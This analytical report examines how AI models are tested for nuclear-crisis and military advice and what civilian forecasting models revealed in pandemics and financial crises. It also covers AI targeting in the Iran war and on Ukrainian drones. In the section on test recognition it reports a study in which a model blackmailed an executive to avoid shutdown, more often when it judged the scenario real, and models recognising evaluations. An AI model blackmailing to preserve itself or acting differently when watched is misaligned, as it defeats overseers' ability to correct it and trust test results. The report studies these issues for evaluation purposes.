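These results can all be correct because the studies tested different situations. Touchent's prompt describes a game that the model is instructed to win, with no penalty for a launch and no mention of civilians. In Jensen's scenarios, the adviser usually has to consider what the other side will do next, and a nuclear threat is available as an option short of use. Payne's players could face retaliation, but they also lost territory whenever the other side escalated further. A reader of only one of these studies would have a firm and probably wrong idea of what GPT-5.2 does in a nuclear crisis.

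### Wording, language and repetition

Small changes to a prompt can also shift the results within a single study. In the version of Touchent's game in which Alpha is already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Touchent then added an instruction to the English prompt about which language to reason in. The model launched in 37 percent of runs when told to reason in Japanese and in 93 percent when told to reason in English. The instruction to reason in English thus more than doubled the launch rate, although the model had presumably been reasoning in English already.

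Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and that a model draws on that writing when it reasons in Japanese. The reasoning fits this explanation, because it often included moral concerns that were not in the prompt. But five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so the effect is not a general safeguard. An evaluator who tested only in English, or with only one standard instruction, would have missed the effect.

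The models' answers also depend heavily on which country they advise. On average across Jensen's eight models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea included a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10 percent for the United States. The added sentences about survival and nuclear strikes raised the share by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues caution that differences between countries may be appropriate, because some states plan to threaten nuclear use early.

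The models sometimes changed their answers when nothing about the crisis had changed, which is harder to excuse. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2, the least consistent model, did this on 42 percent.

A tester who repeats a question only a few times can easily miss this. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. The chance that it never does so in five runs is

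0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

so a third of such testers would report that it always held back. A lower temperature would make the answers steadier, but steadiness is no guarantee of restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation, and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of them.

### What a simulated crisis can show

A model's rate of nuclear recommendations in real crises would be

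Σ P(s) r(s),

where P(s) is the share of real crises that look like situation s, and r(s) is how often the model recommends nuclear use in that situation. Simulations can estimate r(s) for the situations that somebody writes down. They cannot estimate P(s), which the researchers in effect choose when they write the scenarios. By mixing Touchent's games with Jensen's questions in suitable proportions, a tester could give GPT-5.2 almost any rate of nuclear use between 0 and 100 percent.

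Even r(s) depends on the form of the question. Jensen and colleagues offered five options, four of which were escalatory and two of which were nuclear, so a model picking at random would choose a nuclear option 40 percent of the time. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all subjects, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined listed options or attached conditions to them. Real advisers often do this, and they also ask for more information, which no option allowed.

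The stronger conclusions from these studies do not depend on how common the tested situations are. If a developer claims that a model will never recommend a nuclear strike, one clear recommendation to launch one in a plausible scenario refutes the claim. If a model's advice changes when a staff officer asks the same question twice, that is a reason to distrust it in any crisis. Comparisons between models can also be informative if every model gets the same prompts. GLM-4.7 chose nuclear options in 23 percent of its answers to Jensen's escalation questions and ERNIE 4.5 in 8 percent, though a different set of scenarios might change the order.

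A good result supports much less. Restraint in 76 written scenarios is evidence of restraint in a real crisis only if the two are similar in the ways that affect the model's behavior, and somebody has to argue that they are. The GPT-5.2 results suggest that people are bad at guessing which similarities those are. The finding also applies only to the version tested. Companies replace their models every few months, and an armed force would add its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which might change the model's behavior as much as Touchent's single sentence about language did.

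### The trouble with testing on past crises

Testing a model on a real crisis provides realistic events and a known outcome, but the model may have been trained on accounts of that crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the obvious choice because it came close to nuclear war and left an unusually full record. According to Payne, the recorded discussions of President Kennedy's advisers alone run to about 260,000 words. This record and decades of writing about it are almost certainly in every large language model's training data. If a model recommends a naval blockade, a tester cannot tell whether it reached that answer by reasoning or repeated the choice that historians praise. It may also use facts that came out much later, such as the presence of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, which Kennedy's advisers did not know about. Telling the model to ignore everything after October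 1962 would change what it writes, but nobody could check that it had stopped using the information.

Contamination occurs when a model has memorized the outcomes it is tested on, and it can make a useless forecaster look skilled. Suppose a tester asks a model for the outcomes of 30 past crises. The model has memorized 20 of them and guesses the other ten with even odds. It will get about 25 right, or 83 percent, although its forecasts of new crises are no more accurate than a coin toss.

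Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to address this problem in *WARBENCH*, a test of tactical decisions based on 136 conflicts since 1945. They replaced country names with labels such as "Nation A" and removed the names of places and weapons. They also gave models the beginning of each scenario and discarded the scenario if a model's continuation matched the historical record too closely. A second check used the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of a text, which can reveal whether the model saw that text in training. This check worked only for models whose probabilities were available, which excluded the three commercial models that scored best.

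Both checks test for memorised text, but a model can give a battle's outcome from its training data without being able to recite a description of the battle. One result suggests that the models could identify the conflicts even with the names hidden. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. Li and colleagues attribute this to company policies on sensitive subjects, which could explain the difference only if the models could tell the conflicts apart.

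The main findings of *WARBENCH* are still useful because they concern differences between conditions. Nine models recommended actions, and language models scored the recommendations using checklists written by experts in military law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the laws of war in 92 percent of the decisions that tested compliance, and the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, did so in 31 percent. When the researchers compressed the small model further to run on limited hardware, its compliance fell to 7.5 percent. Memory of past wars is unlikely to explain that drop, since the scenarios stayed the same. The scores for the large models are less certain, partly because three of the nine models also served as judges.

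Fictional crises solve part of the problem because a model cannot remember their outcomes, but it can still recognise the real events they resemble. Payne's two leaders are a young, Harvard-educated president who worries about looking weak and a premier of humble origins with a taste for dramatic gestures. They resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne defends the resemblance because it lets models use relevant knowledge, and points out that the models did not simply copy history, since Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided nuclear war while the models used nuclear weapons freely. But the models may have copied other sources, such as Cold War strategists' writing about limited nuclear war, or thrillers in which the missiles are usually launched. A fictional crisis also has no true outcome, so it cannot show whether a model's advice was good.

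Events that happened after a model's training data ends are probably the best material for testing its forecasts, because their outcomes are known and the model cannot have memorised them. But there are few such events, and none so far is a nuclear war. They are also useful only for a short time, since the next version of the model will have been trained on accounts of them, and even the current version may find the answer if it can search the web. Question writers usually know what happened and may unknowingly include the details that turned out to matter. Like older crises, these events can test a model's forecasts but not its advice.

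### Whether a model takes the crisis for a test

These results apply to real crises only if models treat them as they treat invented ones. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that the agents' actions would have real consequences, and did not mention that the world was a simulation. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. With this framing, Claude Sonnet launched a strike in up to 97 percent of English runs, so its behaviour depended heavily on what kind of situation the prompt described.

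Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) found a related effect. The study gave 16 models access to the email of fictional companies. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs when it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it said the situation was a test.

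The gap is large, but what the model wrote, not the researchers, determined which group each run fell into. Perhaps more careful reasoning led the model both to spot the test and to reject blackmail, in which case the suspicion itself may have had little effect. What a model writes about its situation may also differ from what drives its choice. An experiment that randomly varied the clues, such as implausible names or a suspiciously convenient email, would give better evidence of cause and effect.

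*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports a test in which a newer model, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and one that considers it every time may pay it little attention. But testers can learn very little from the remaining 4 percent of cases about how the model behaves when it does not consider the possibility.

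For a nuclear crisis the suspicion would usually be correct, which makes it hard to train away. Suppose a model meets 10,000 invented nuclear crises, in training and testing, for every real one. Suppose also that the details in front of it are 100 times more likely to appear in a real crisis than in an invented one. The odds that it is looking at a test are then

10,000 / 100 = 100 to 1.

A model that reasoned well would conclude that a crisis was a test, and would therefore misjudge a real one, when the mistake would matter most. Running more tests would make any given crisis even less likely to be real. Developers could tell the model to treat every crisis as real. This seems sensible, but the only way to check whether the model obeyed would be to simulate more crises.

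Mistaking an exercise for a real crisis can also do harm. Testers usually want a model to respond as it would in a real crisis, but a model connected to real communications during an exercise could send a warning to real units.

It is also unclear which way test recognition distorts the results. Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it said it was in a test, so its test results may be too reassuring. But Claude Sonnet was more willing to launch in a game than to discuss a strike directly, so Touchent's results may be too alarming. A tester can at least measure how much the label matters by running the same crisis labelled as real, labelled as an exercise and unlabelled. If the advice hardly changes, test recognition is less of a worry. If it changes a lot, the tester cannot take the results at face value and still does not know which of them would hold in a real crisis.

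### Tests built from real usage

Tests can be made harder to recognise by building them from real user requests. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method that takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the last answer, and has a new model write that answer instead. These conversations contain the typing errors, half-explained problems and changes of subject that invented prompts tend to lack. A defence ministry could do the same with the questions its staff ask a model every day, and would probably find faults in summaries, translations and supply plans that an invented test would miss.

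This method requires logs of real use, and no log contains the questions that officers would ask a model during a nuclear war. Testers could edit a peacetime log, for example by inserting a report of incoming missiles, but the inserted part would be as artificial as any other scenario. More extreme events also require them to rewrite more of the log, because unchanged messages about next week's leave, for example, would give the model good evidence that the report is false.

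Replaying a log also tests only one answer at a time. This is often enough in ordinary use, because the user's question does not depend much on what the new model would have said earlier. In a crisis, the first piece of advice may change what the leaders do, how the enemy responds and therefore every later question. The log records only what followed from the old advice, so testers have to simulate what would follow from the new advice.

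Military exercises come closer to a real crisis, since staffs exchange realistic messages under time pressure for days. A force could give a model the same messages and record its advice. But staffs commonly label the messages as part of an exercise, and a model can read the label. Removing the label would make the test more realistic for the model, but it would also remove the safeguard that stops people from mistaking an imaginary attack for a real one.

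## Predictive models in the pandemic and in financial crises

COVID-19 and the financial crisis of 2007–08 exposed civilian predictive models to the kind of change that a war would bring. Hospitals, health agencies and banks were using such models during these crises and recorded the results. Prediction was easier than it would be for military models in a war because nobody was trying to fool the models, although people's reactions still changed the outcomes.

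### A hospital alarm in the first wave of COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American health-records company Epic, estimates each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted its alerts before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a typical day rose from 9 percent (953 of 10,159) three weeks before those cases to 21 percent (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after.

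The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. Even if none of the missing 3,525 patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 953/6,634, or about 14 percent. The cancellations therefore cannot explain the whole rise to 21 percent or the 43 percent increase in the total number of alerts. The extra alerts presumably came from sicker patients, many of them with COVID-19.

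Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether accuracy fell. Many of the alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 patients often became critically ill. But hospitals had designed many responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could lead staff to the wrong next step. At the University of Michigan, nurses said they were getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient.

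The hospital could see the number of alerts change before anyone knew which alerts were right. A military unit could likewise count how many targets a recogniser reports per hour and treat a sudden jump as a sign that conditions have changed. A steady count would be less informative, because false alarms can rise while correct detections fall.

Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The new version scored a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 82 to 92 percent of the time, but results varied a lot between institutions and many alerts were false. Good results at one hospital may therefore not hold at another, even without a pandemic.

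### Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

From April 2020, American health officials and a university laboratory collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks, ending in October 2021. One was a baseline whose central forecast was that deaths would stay at the previous week's level. Eighteen of the other 27 did better than the baseline. An ensemble of the teams' forecasts had 39 percent less error than the baseline and beat every individual model.

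The ensemble's uncertainty estimates were also fairly realistic. Its 95 percent ranges contained the reported number of deaths 90 percent of the time, compared with only 31 to 34 percent for three individual models. Extra data, such as records of people's movements, did not guarantee better forecasts. Three of the seven best individual models used only counts of cases, hospital admissions or deaths.

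The forecasts were least reliable when officials most needed them. Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some fast-moving waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent ranges contained the actual number of deaths less than 80 percent of the time. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 percent more error than forecasts one week ahead. But Cramer and colleagues warn that judging models only at turning points would reward false alarms.

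By the time the evaluation began, the United States had recorded about 50,000 deaths, so the teams could fit their models to data from the pandemic itself and correct them every week. The results are therefore good evidence that models can become useful some weeks after conditions change, but they are not evidence about models finished beforehand. An army at war would also have worse data, because enemies do not regularly report their losses.

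### Pandemic exercises and a ranking

Governments had rehearsed for a pandemic. In October 2016 about 950 British officials and health workers took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. In 2019 the US government ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation in which an influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000.

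The United States reached that number of COVID-19 deaths in about May 2021 and later passed 1.1 million. The organisers had chosen the death toll themselves, so the rough match is not a success for the exercise. The participants' findings about their own institutions are more useful evidence.

Both exercises exposed faults that governments then failed to fix. Cygnus showed that social care would struggle if hospitals had to discharge patients quickly. In spring 2020 English hospitals sent about 25,000 patients to care homes in a month, many of them untested. Crimson Contagion found shortages of protective equipment and ventilators, and confusion over which federal agency was in charge. A few months later, American states were bidding against each other for masks. Britain's public inquiry heard that the government had fully carried out only eight of Cygnus's 22 recommendations by June 2020,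 partly because officials had moved to planning for Brexit.

The scenarios also missed other problems. British planners assumed that they could not stop an influenza pandemic from spreading, so they prepared to cope with the sick and the dead. They had no detailed plan for a national lockdown, and their exercise started in the seventh week, so it could not test whether early containment would work. Crimson Contagion's main findings did not include the failure that the US experienced in February 2020, when the first official test kits gave unreliable results.

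Britain had considered the threat of a coronavirus before COVID-19. In 2016, an exercise called Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. South Korea changed its laws and testing system after a MERS outbreak in 2015, which probably helps explain its faster response in 2020.

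The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their preparedness. It ranked the United States first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand came 35th with 54, and had far fewer Covid deaths per person than either. A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found no clear link between such scores and infection rates, although countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections per person.

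A later study in *BMJ Global Health* (2023), co-written by people who had worked on the index, adjusted for countries' age structures and unreported deaths. It found that higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality, with the United States as a notable exception. The adjustments are reasonable, since poor countries often have young populations and incomplete death records. But researchers chose them after the results were known, and since the top-ranked country was an exception, the ranking gives little reason for confidence about any particular country. The index mostly measured capacities such as laboratories and plans, which help only if leaders use them.

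### Value at risk

Banks have a more exact record, because their regulators require them to compare a forecast with an outcome every trading day. The forecast is called value at risk. Suppose a bank takes the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days and calculates what its present holdings would have gained or lost on each. The six worst losses are $31 million, $24 million, $19 million, $14 million, $12 million and $10 million. The bank's one-day value at risk at the 99 percent level is then $10 million, because the loss was larger on only five of the 500 days, or 1 percent. Value at risk does not measure how much larger such losses can be.

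An exception is a day when the loss exceeds value at risk. A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct model at the 99 percent level should produce two or three exceptions a year. If exceptions were independent, ten or more would occur in only about one year in 4,000. The counts below come from UBS's *Registration Document* (2009), O'Brien and Szerszen's *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014), and *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (2021) by Abboud, Anderson and colleagues.

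| Banks | Period | Exceptions expected | Exceptions observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 2007 | 2 or 3 | 29 |
| UBS | 2008 | 2 or 3 | 50 |
| Five large US banks | From June 2007 through the financial crisis | 1 percent of days | 2.7 to 10 percent of days, depending on the bank |
| Nine large US banks | First quarter of 2020 | About 6 in total | 57 in total |

UBS had 50 exceptions in 2008 even though it had removed its illiquid US mortgage investments from the calculation at the start of that year. According to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007), the bank's exceptions in 2007 were its first since 1998. A check of the model in 2006 would therefore have found almost no exceptions.

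O'Brien and Szerszen found the same pattern at the five unnamed American banks. Before June 2007 there were almost no exceptions, and value at risk was typically about twice as high as it needed to be. Over the calm and crisis periods combined, the exception rate at four of the five banks was statistically compatible with the intended 1 percent. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would have approved most of the models, although they overstated risk in the calm years and greatly understated it in the crisis.

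The models were slow partly because they used a long history. UBS used five years, or about 1,250 days, so its value at risk was roughly the 13th worst loss in the sample. If a crisis brings five losses bigger than any before, the 13th worst loss is still only the eighth worst from the calm years. A crisis loss sets the figure only after there have been 13 of them. With one year of data it takes only three, but the crisis then drops out of the data a year after it ends. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a model that raises its estimate quickly after large price moves. It had fewer exceptions than the banks' own models, and they did not cluster, but there were still too many.

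*Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) describes how UBS treated top-rated slices of mortgage pools as if they were ordinary top-rated company bonds. The slices were safe while house prices rose, because few borrowers defaulted at once. When prices fell across the country, many defaulted together. UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage securities in 2007. A faster model would not have corrected this mistake, because UBS's records of bond prices described a different kind of investment and could not have shown the danger.

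Exception counts are also a poor guide to which banks will fail. When the trade press compared banks in autumn 2007, Lehman Brothers had reported only three exceptions for the year. That record looked good because Lehman used the 95 percent level, at which about one day in 20 should be an exception. It went bankrupt in September 2008 after losing access to funding, a danger that a one-day estimate of trading losses does not cover.

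### Whether the model or the market was at fault

In March 2020, markets moved more violently than in 2008. The VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, rose by 24.9 points in one day, while its 99th-percentile daily rise in 2007–09 was 7.0 points. Abboud and colleagues tried several standard models on a simple mix of stocks and bonds. The best had six exceptions in the quarter, about the same as the nine banks' average of 6.3. They concluded that the exceptions were mostly due to unusual markets rather than bad models. Regulators excluded the exceptions of 6–27 March, which would otherwise have raised the banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion.

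That may have been sensible policy, since banks needed their capital during the crash, but it is a less convincing defence of the models. A bank may be blameless for using a standard method when every such method fails at once, but its forecast was still wrong about ten times as often as it should have been. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) also found that exceptions in the previous ten business days and the level of the VIX predicted further exceptions, so the banks' models were leaving out information that was available at the time.

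The argument returned when American tariffs unsettled markets in 2025, and bankers again blamed the market. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that JP Morgan had its third cluster of exceptions in a row and its capital multiplier rose to 3.5. That multiplier corresponds to six exceptions in 250 days on the scale that Abboud and colleagues give.

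### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

A stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a specified disaster, even one that does not appear in recent data. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies the US government created to support home lending, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages in 2008. From 2002, their regulator tested every quarter whether they could survive ten bad years. That year, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag called the risk of insolvency "effectively zero" for a company that met the standard. Both companies passed for 24 quarters in a row, but the government took them over in September 2008, and they eventually received $187.5 billion of public money.

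In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the stress test's model for the most common type of mortgage. They gave it the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so its errors could not be due to a poorly chosen scenario. The model still predicted that about 0.5 percent of loans would default within two years, but the actual figure was about 2 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008.

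The model assumed that borrowers would keep defaulting for the same reasons and at the same rates as before, which proved false. The regulator had fitted it to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. In the older data, a borrower who had put down less than 10 percent of the price was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down more than 40 percent. By the end of 2008, the ratio was about 16. Lenders had also begun to make more loans without checking the borrower's income, and the model had no variable for this.

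When Frame and colleagues refitted the model every quarter with newer loans, its errors during the housing bust fell by about half. Adding credit scores, loan documentation and local unemployment helped further. With these changes, the test would have shown a shortage of capital about a year before the companies failed. The regulator could have obtained most of this information, but the law required it to publish the full model, which made changes cumbersome.

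The test had two other weaknesses. It assumed that house prices would rise for ten quarters and then fall by 11 percent from their peak, but they fell by 18 percent. With the real price path and the improved model, the test would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006. Frame and colleagues do not consider the mild scenario a flaw in itself, because a test severe enough to rule out every failure might cost more than it is worth. The test also ignored future lending, and loans made in 2007 and 2008 contributed most to the companies' failure. A military force has a similar gap in its testing if it approves a system on its present equipment and then changes the equipment during a war.

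### Stress tests that held up better

In early 2009 the US government tested the 19 largest American banking groups and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion in new capital in total. Investors widely believed the results, and none of the 19 failed. Unlike the mortgage regulator, the government designed its test during the crisis, when it could see how borrowers were defaulting, and promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately. That promise helped produce the stability that the test was supposed to predict, so the banks' survival is only partial evidence that the loss estimates were accurate.

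The large American banks also survived 2020, after a decade of annual tests had led them to hold more capital. That year's test scenario was a poor forecast. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 1.34 percentage points from peak to trough in the first quarter, more than twice the 0.60-point fall in the scenario. Extra capital can protect a bank even when the test predicts the wrong disaster, which is probably the best argument for such tests. But the government also spent trillions of dollars supporting households and companies, so nobody knows how the banks would have done without it.

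Other stress tests have failed since 2009. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the Federal Reserve's annual test, but passing it would have offered little reassurance, because the severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates.

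### Why AI may learn little from financial crises

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that these difficulties will also limit AI. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), they point out that crises are infrequent and differ from one another, which leaves machine learning with little to learn from. Daníelsson (2021) distinguishes this problem from everyday supervision, where a program can learn from frequent events. A program meant to prevent a crisis decades away has very few examples, and the link between its actions and the outcome is highly uncertain.

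Collecting data for longer does not necessarily solve the problem, because people change the financial system after each crisis. Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) explains that financial institutions respond strategically to attempts to control them and may not themselves know how they would react to extreme stress. If regulators ban the trades that caused the last crisis, traders look for others, and the old data become less relevant. An enemy who adapts poses a similar problem, although a bank is usually trying to make money rather than defeat a model.

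Crises may have more in common than this suggests. In *Credit Growth, the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction* (2020), Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues used records from 17 countries going back to 1870. Their machine learning models predicted crises better than a standard statistical model, mainly from rapid growth in lending and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. But in *Does Machine Learning Help Us Predict Banking Crises?* (2019), Beutel, List and von Schweinitz found that a simple statistical model did better than machine learning when each forecast used only earlier data. Even the favourable result is about predicting crises, and does not show that a program would choose the right actions once one began.

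AI could also change the crises themselves. In a theoretical model, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) found that it could either calm the financial system or destabilise it, depending on the severity of the shock and the objectives people give it. In a mild shock, fast programs may buy when prices fall too far. In a severe one, each may predict that the others are about to sell and try to sell first, so a crisis that would have taken days could take minutes. No banking crisis on the scale of 2008 has tested this theory since banks began to use modern AI.

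Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that most institutions will probably run the same few models, so their errors would coincide, while human traders disagree more. He also warns that people trust AI more as it performs well in normal times, though it has learned little about rare extremes. The value-at-risk record supports this second warning. UBS went almost nine years without an exception, and as its record improved, people had less reason to hold extra capital for the year when the model would fail.

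## AI systems in the wars of the 2020s

The United States, Ukraine and Israel have all used AI systems in recent wars, so some of the wartime data that testers lacked now exist. But nobody requires armed forces to publish how often their AI systems are wrong, whereas regulators require banks to count the days on which their risk forecasts fail. Most of the published figures measure activity, such as the number of targets processed or the hours saved. Much less is public about how often a system misidentified something, contributed to civilian deaths or missed a real target.

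### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

In the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American staffs planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed a method of attack and the munitions to use.

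Maven has mostly relied on computer vision to find objects in images, but its developers recently added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude (Steckler, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, 2026). Public accounts of what Claude did are vague. Steckler writes that it streamlined operators' work, while Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. The difference matters for testing because a model that summarises reports may leave out a warning, while one that ranks targets may put a wrong one at the top. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot (quoted in Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026).

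Kane and Chaudhry report about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed per day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that Claude had raised it to 5,000. At 5,000 a day, staffs would have processed 190,000 targets in 38 days, almost 15 times the number of strikes, so that figure is probably a peak or a capacity. None of these numbers measures how many targets were correctly identified.

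The accuracy figures that critics quote for Maven predate the war. Air Force Times reports roughly 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts, with Maven falling below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they describe an older version of the system. It is also unclear whether the 60 percent is the share of objects Maven found or the share of its labels that were right.

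These figures cannot be turned into a number of mistaken strikes, because people check the targets. Suppose a program proposes n targets, a share e of them are wrong, and the staff catch a share c of the wrong ones. The number of mistaken strikes is then

n × e × (1 − c).

If a program proposes 1,000 targets, 5 percent of them wrong, and staff catch 90 percent of the errors, there are 5 mistaken strikes. If it proposes 5,000 targets with the same error rate and the hurried staff catch only 60 percent of the errors, there are 100. Five times as many targets lead to 20 times as many mistakes. Proposing targets faster can therefore make the results worse even if the software is just as accurate, unless the force also adds people to check the targets.

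Much of the dispute over these systems is about c. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a critical research group, argued in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that accuracy of 30 to 60 percent is not really different from indiscriminate targeting. That would follow if people approved nearly everything the software proposed, which she thinks is common under time pressure. Cooper said that humans decide, but not how often they reject a proposal, so her argument remains unanswered. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not ensure control. But nobody has published a value of c for the Iran campaign, so neither side can show that it is right.

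### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had struck it with two cruise missiles, and the mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

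The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings. If the mission is right, a test of whether missiles hit their aim points would count this strike as a success, even though the people who chose the aim point may have mistakenly believed that the building was military.

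A preliminary Pentagon investigation found in March that the United States was at fault for the strike on the school and might have used outdated targeting data, according to press reports summarised by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the finding, who said Central Command had relied on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the military's target databases. The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the records apparently still listed the site as part of that compound.

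Whether AI contributed remains disputed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources who said people were at fault. In October, Bloomberg cited people involved in the military's internal review who said Maven had played a role. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven included the school in its recommended targets, and some staff trusted those recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

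These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. No published finding indicates that a vision model mistook an image of the school for a barracks. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven passed on an error that was already in the records, and its recommendation may have made the error look more credible. The speed of the campaign may also have left less time for checking, although nobody has shown that staff with more time would have caught the error. Claude's role, if any, is unknown. If Maven selected the site with an ordinary database search, it is debatable whether the software's contribution involved AI at all.

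Sources also disagree about how easy the mistake was to see. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, refers to later reports that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If such a note existed, a language model would have been well suited to searching thousands of records for similar notes. Some targeting experts want more automation for this reason, including automatic checks against public maps.

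The fault in the records existed before the war, so the Defense Intelligence Agency could have looked for it in peacetime, just as the US Navy could have tested its torpedoes. If 1 percent of target records were badly out of date, an audit comparing 300 randomly chosen records with recent satellite images would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one outdated record. A test of Maven that treated the records as correct would have found none, however many targets it included.

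An official told KEYT, an American television station, that Central Command had received the investigation's findings in April and that the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 23 October. Bloomberg reported, according to EconoTimes, that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

### Machine vision on Ukrainian drones

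In Ukraine, AI often does a much narrower job. The pilot of a small attack drone watches its camera feed, flies towards a vehicle and selects it on the screen. Near the ground, hills may block the radio signal, and many vehicles carry jammers. With terminal guidance, a program on the drone tracks the selected object in successive images and steers towards it after the signal is lost. Steckler reports that one Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. Many units instead connect the drone to the pilot by a long optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect.

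The most quoted evidence is a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The center found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, though Steckler notes that the strikes remain imprecise. If the figures are right, a unit needs on average 5 to 10 drones to reach one target without AI assistance and fewer than two with it. Crews would notice an improvement that large, and the number of companies developing AI navigation modules suggests that it is real.

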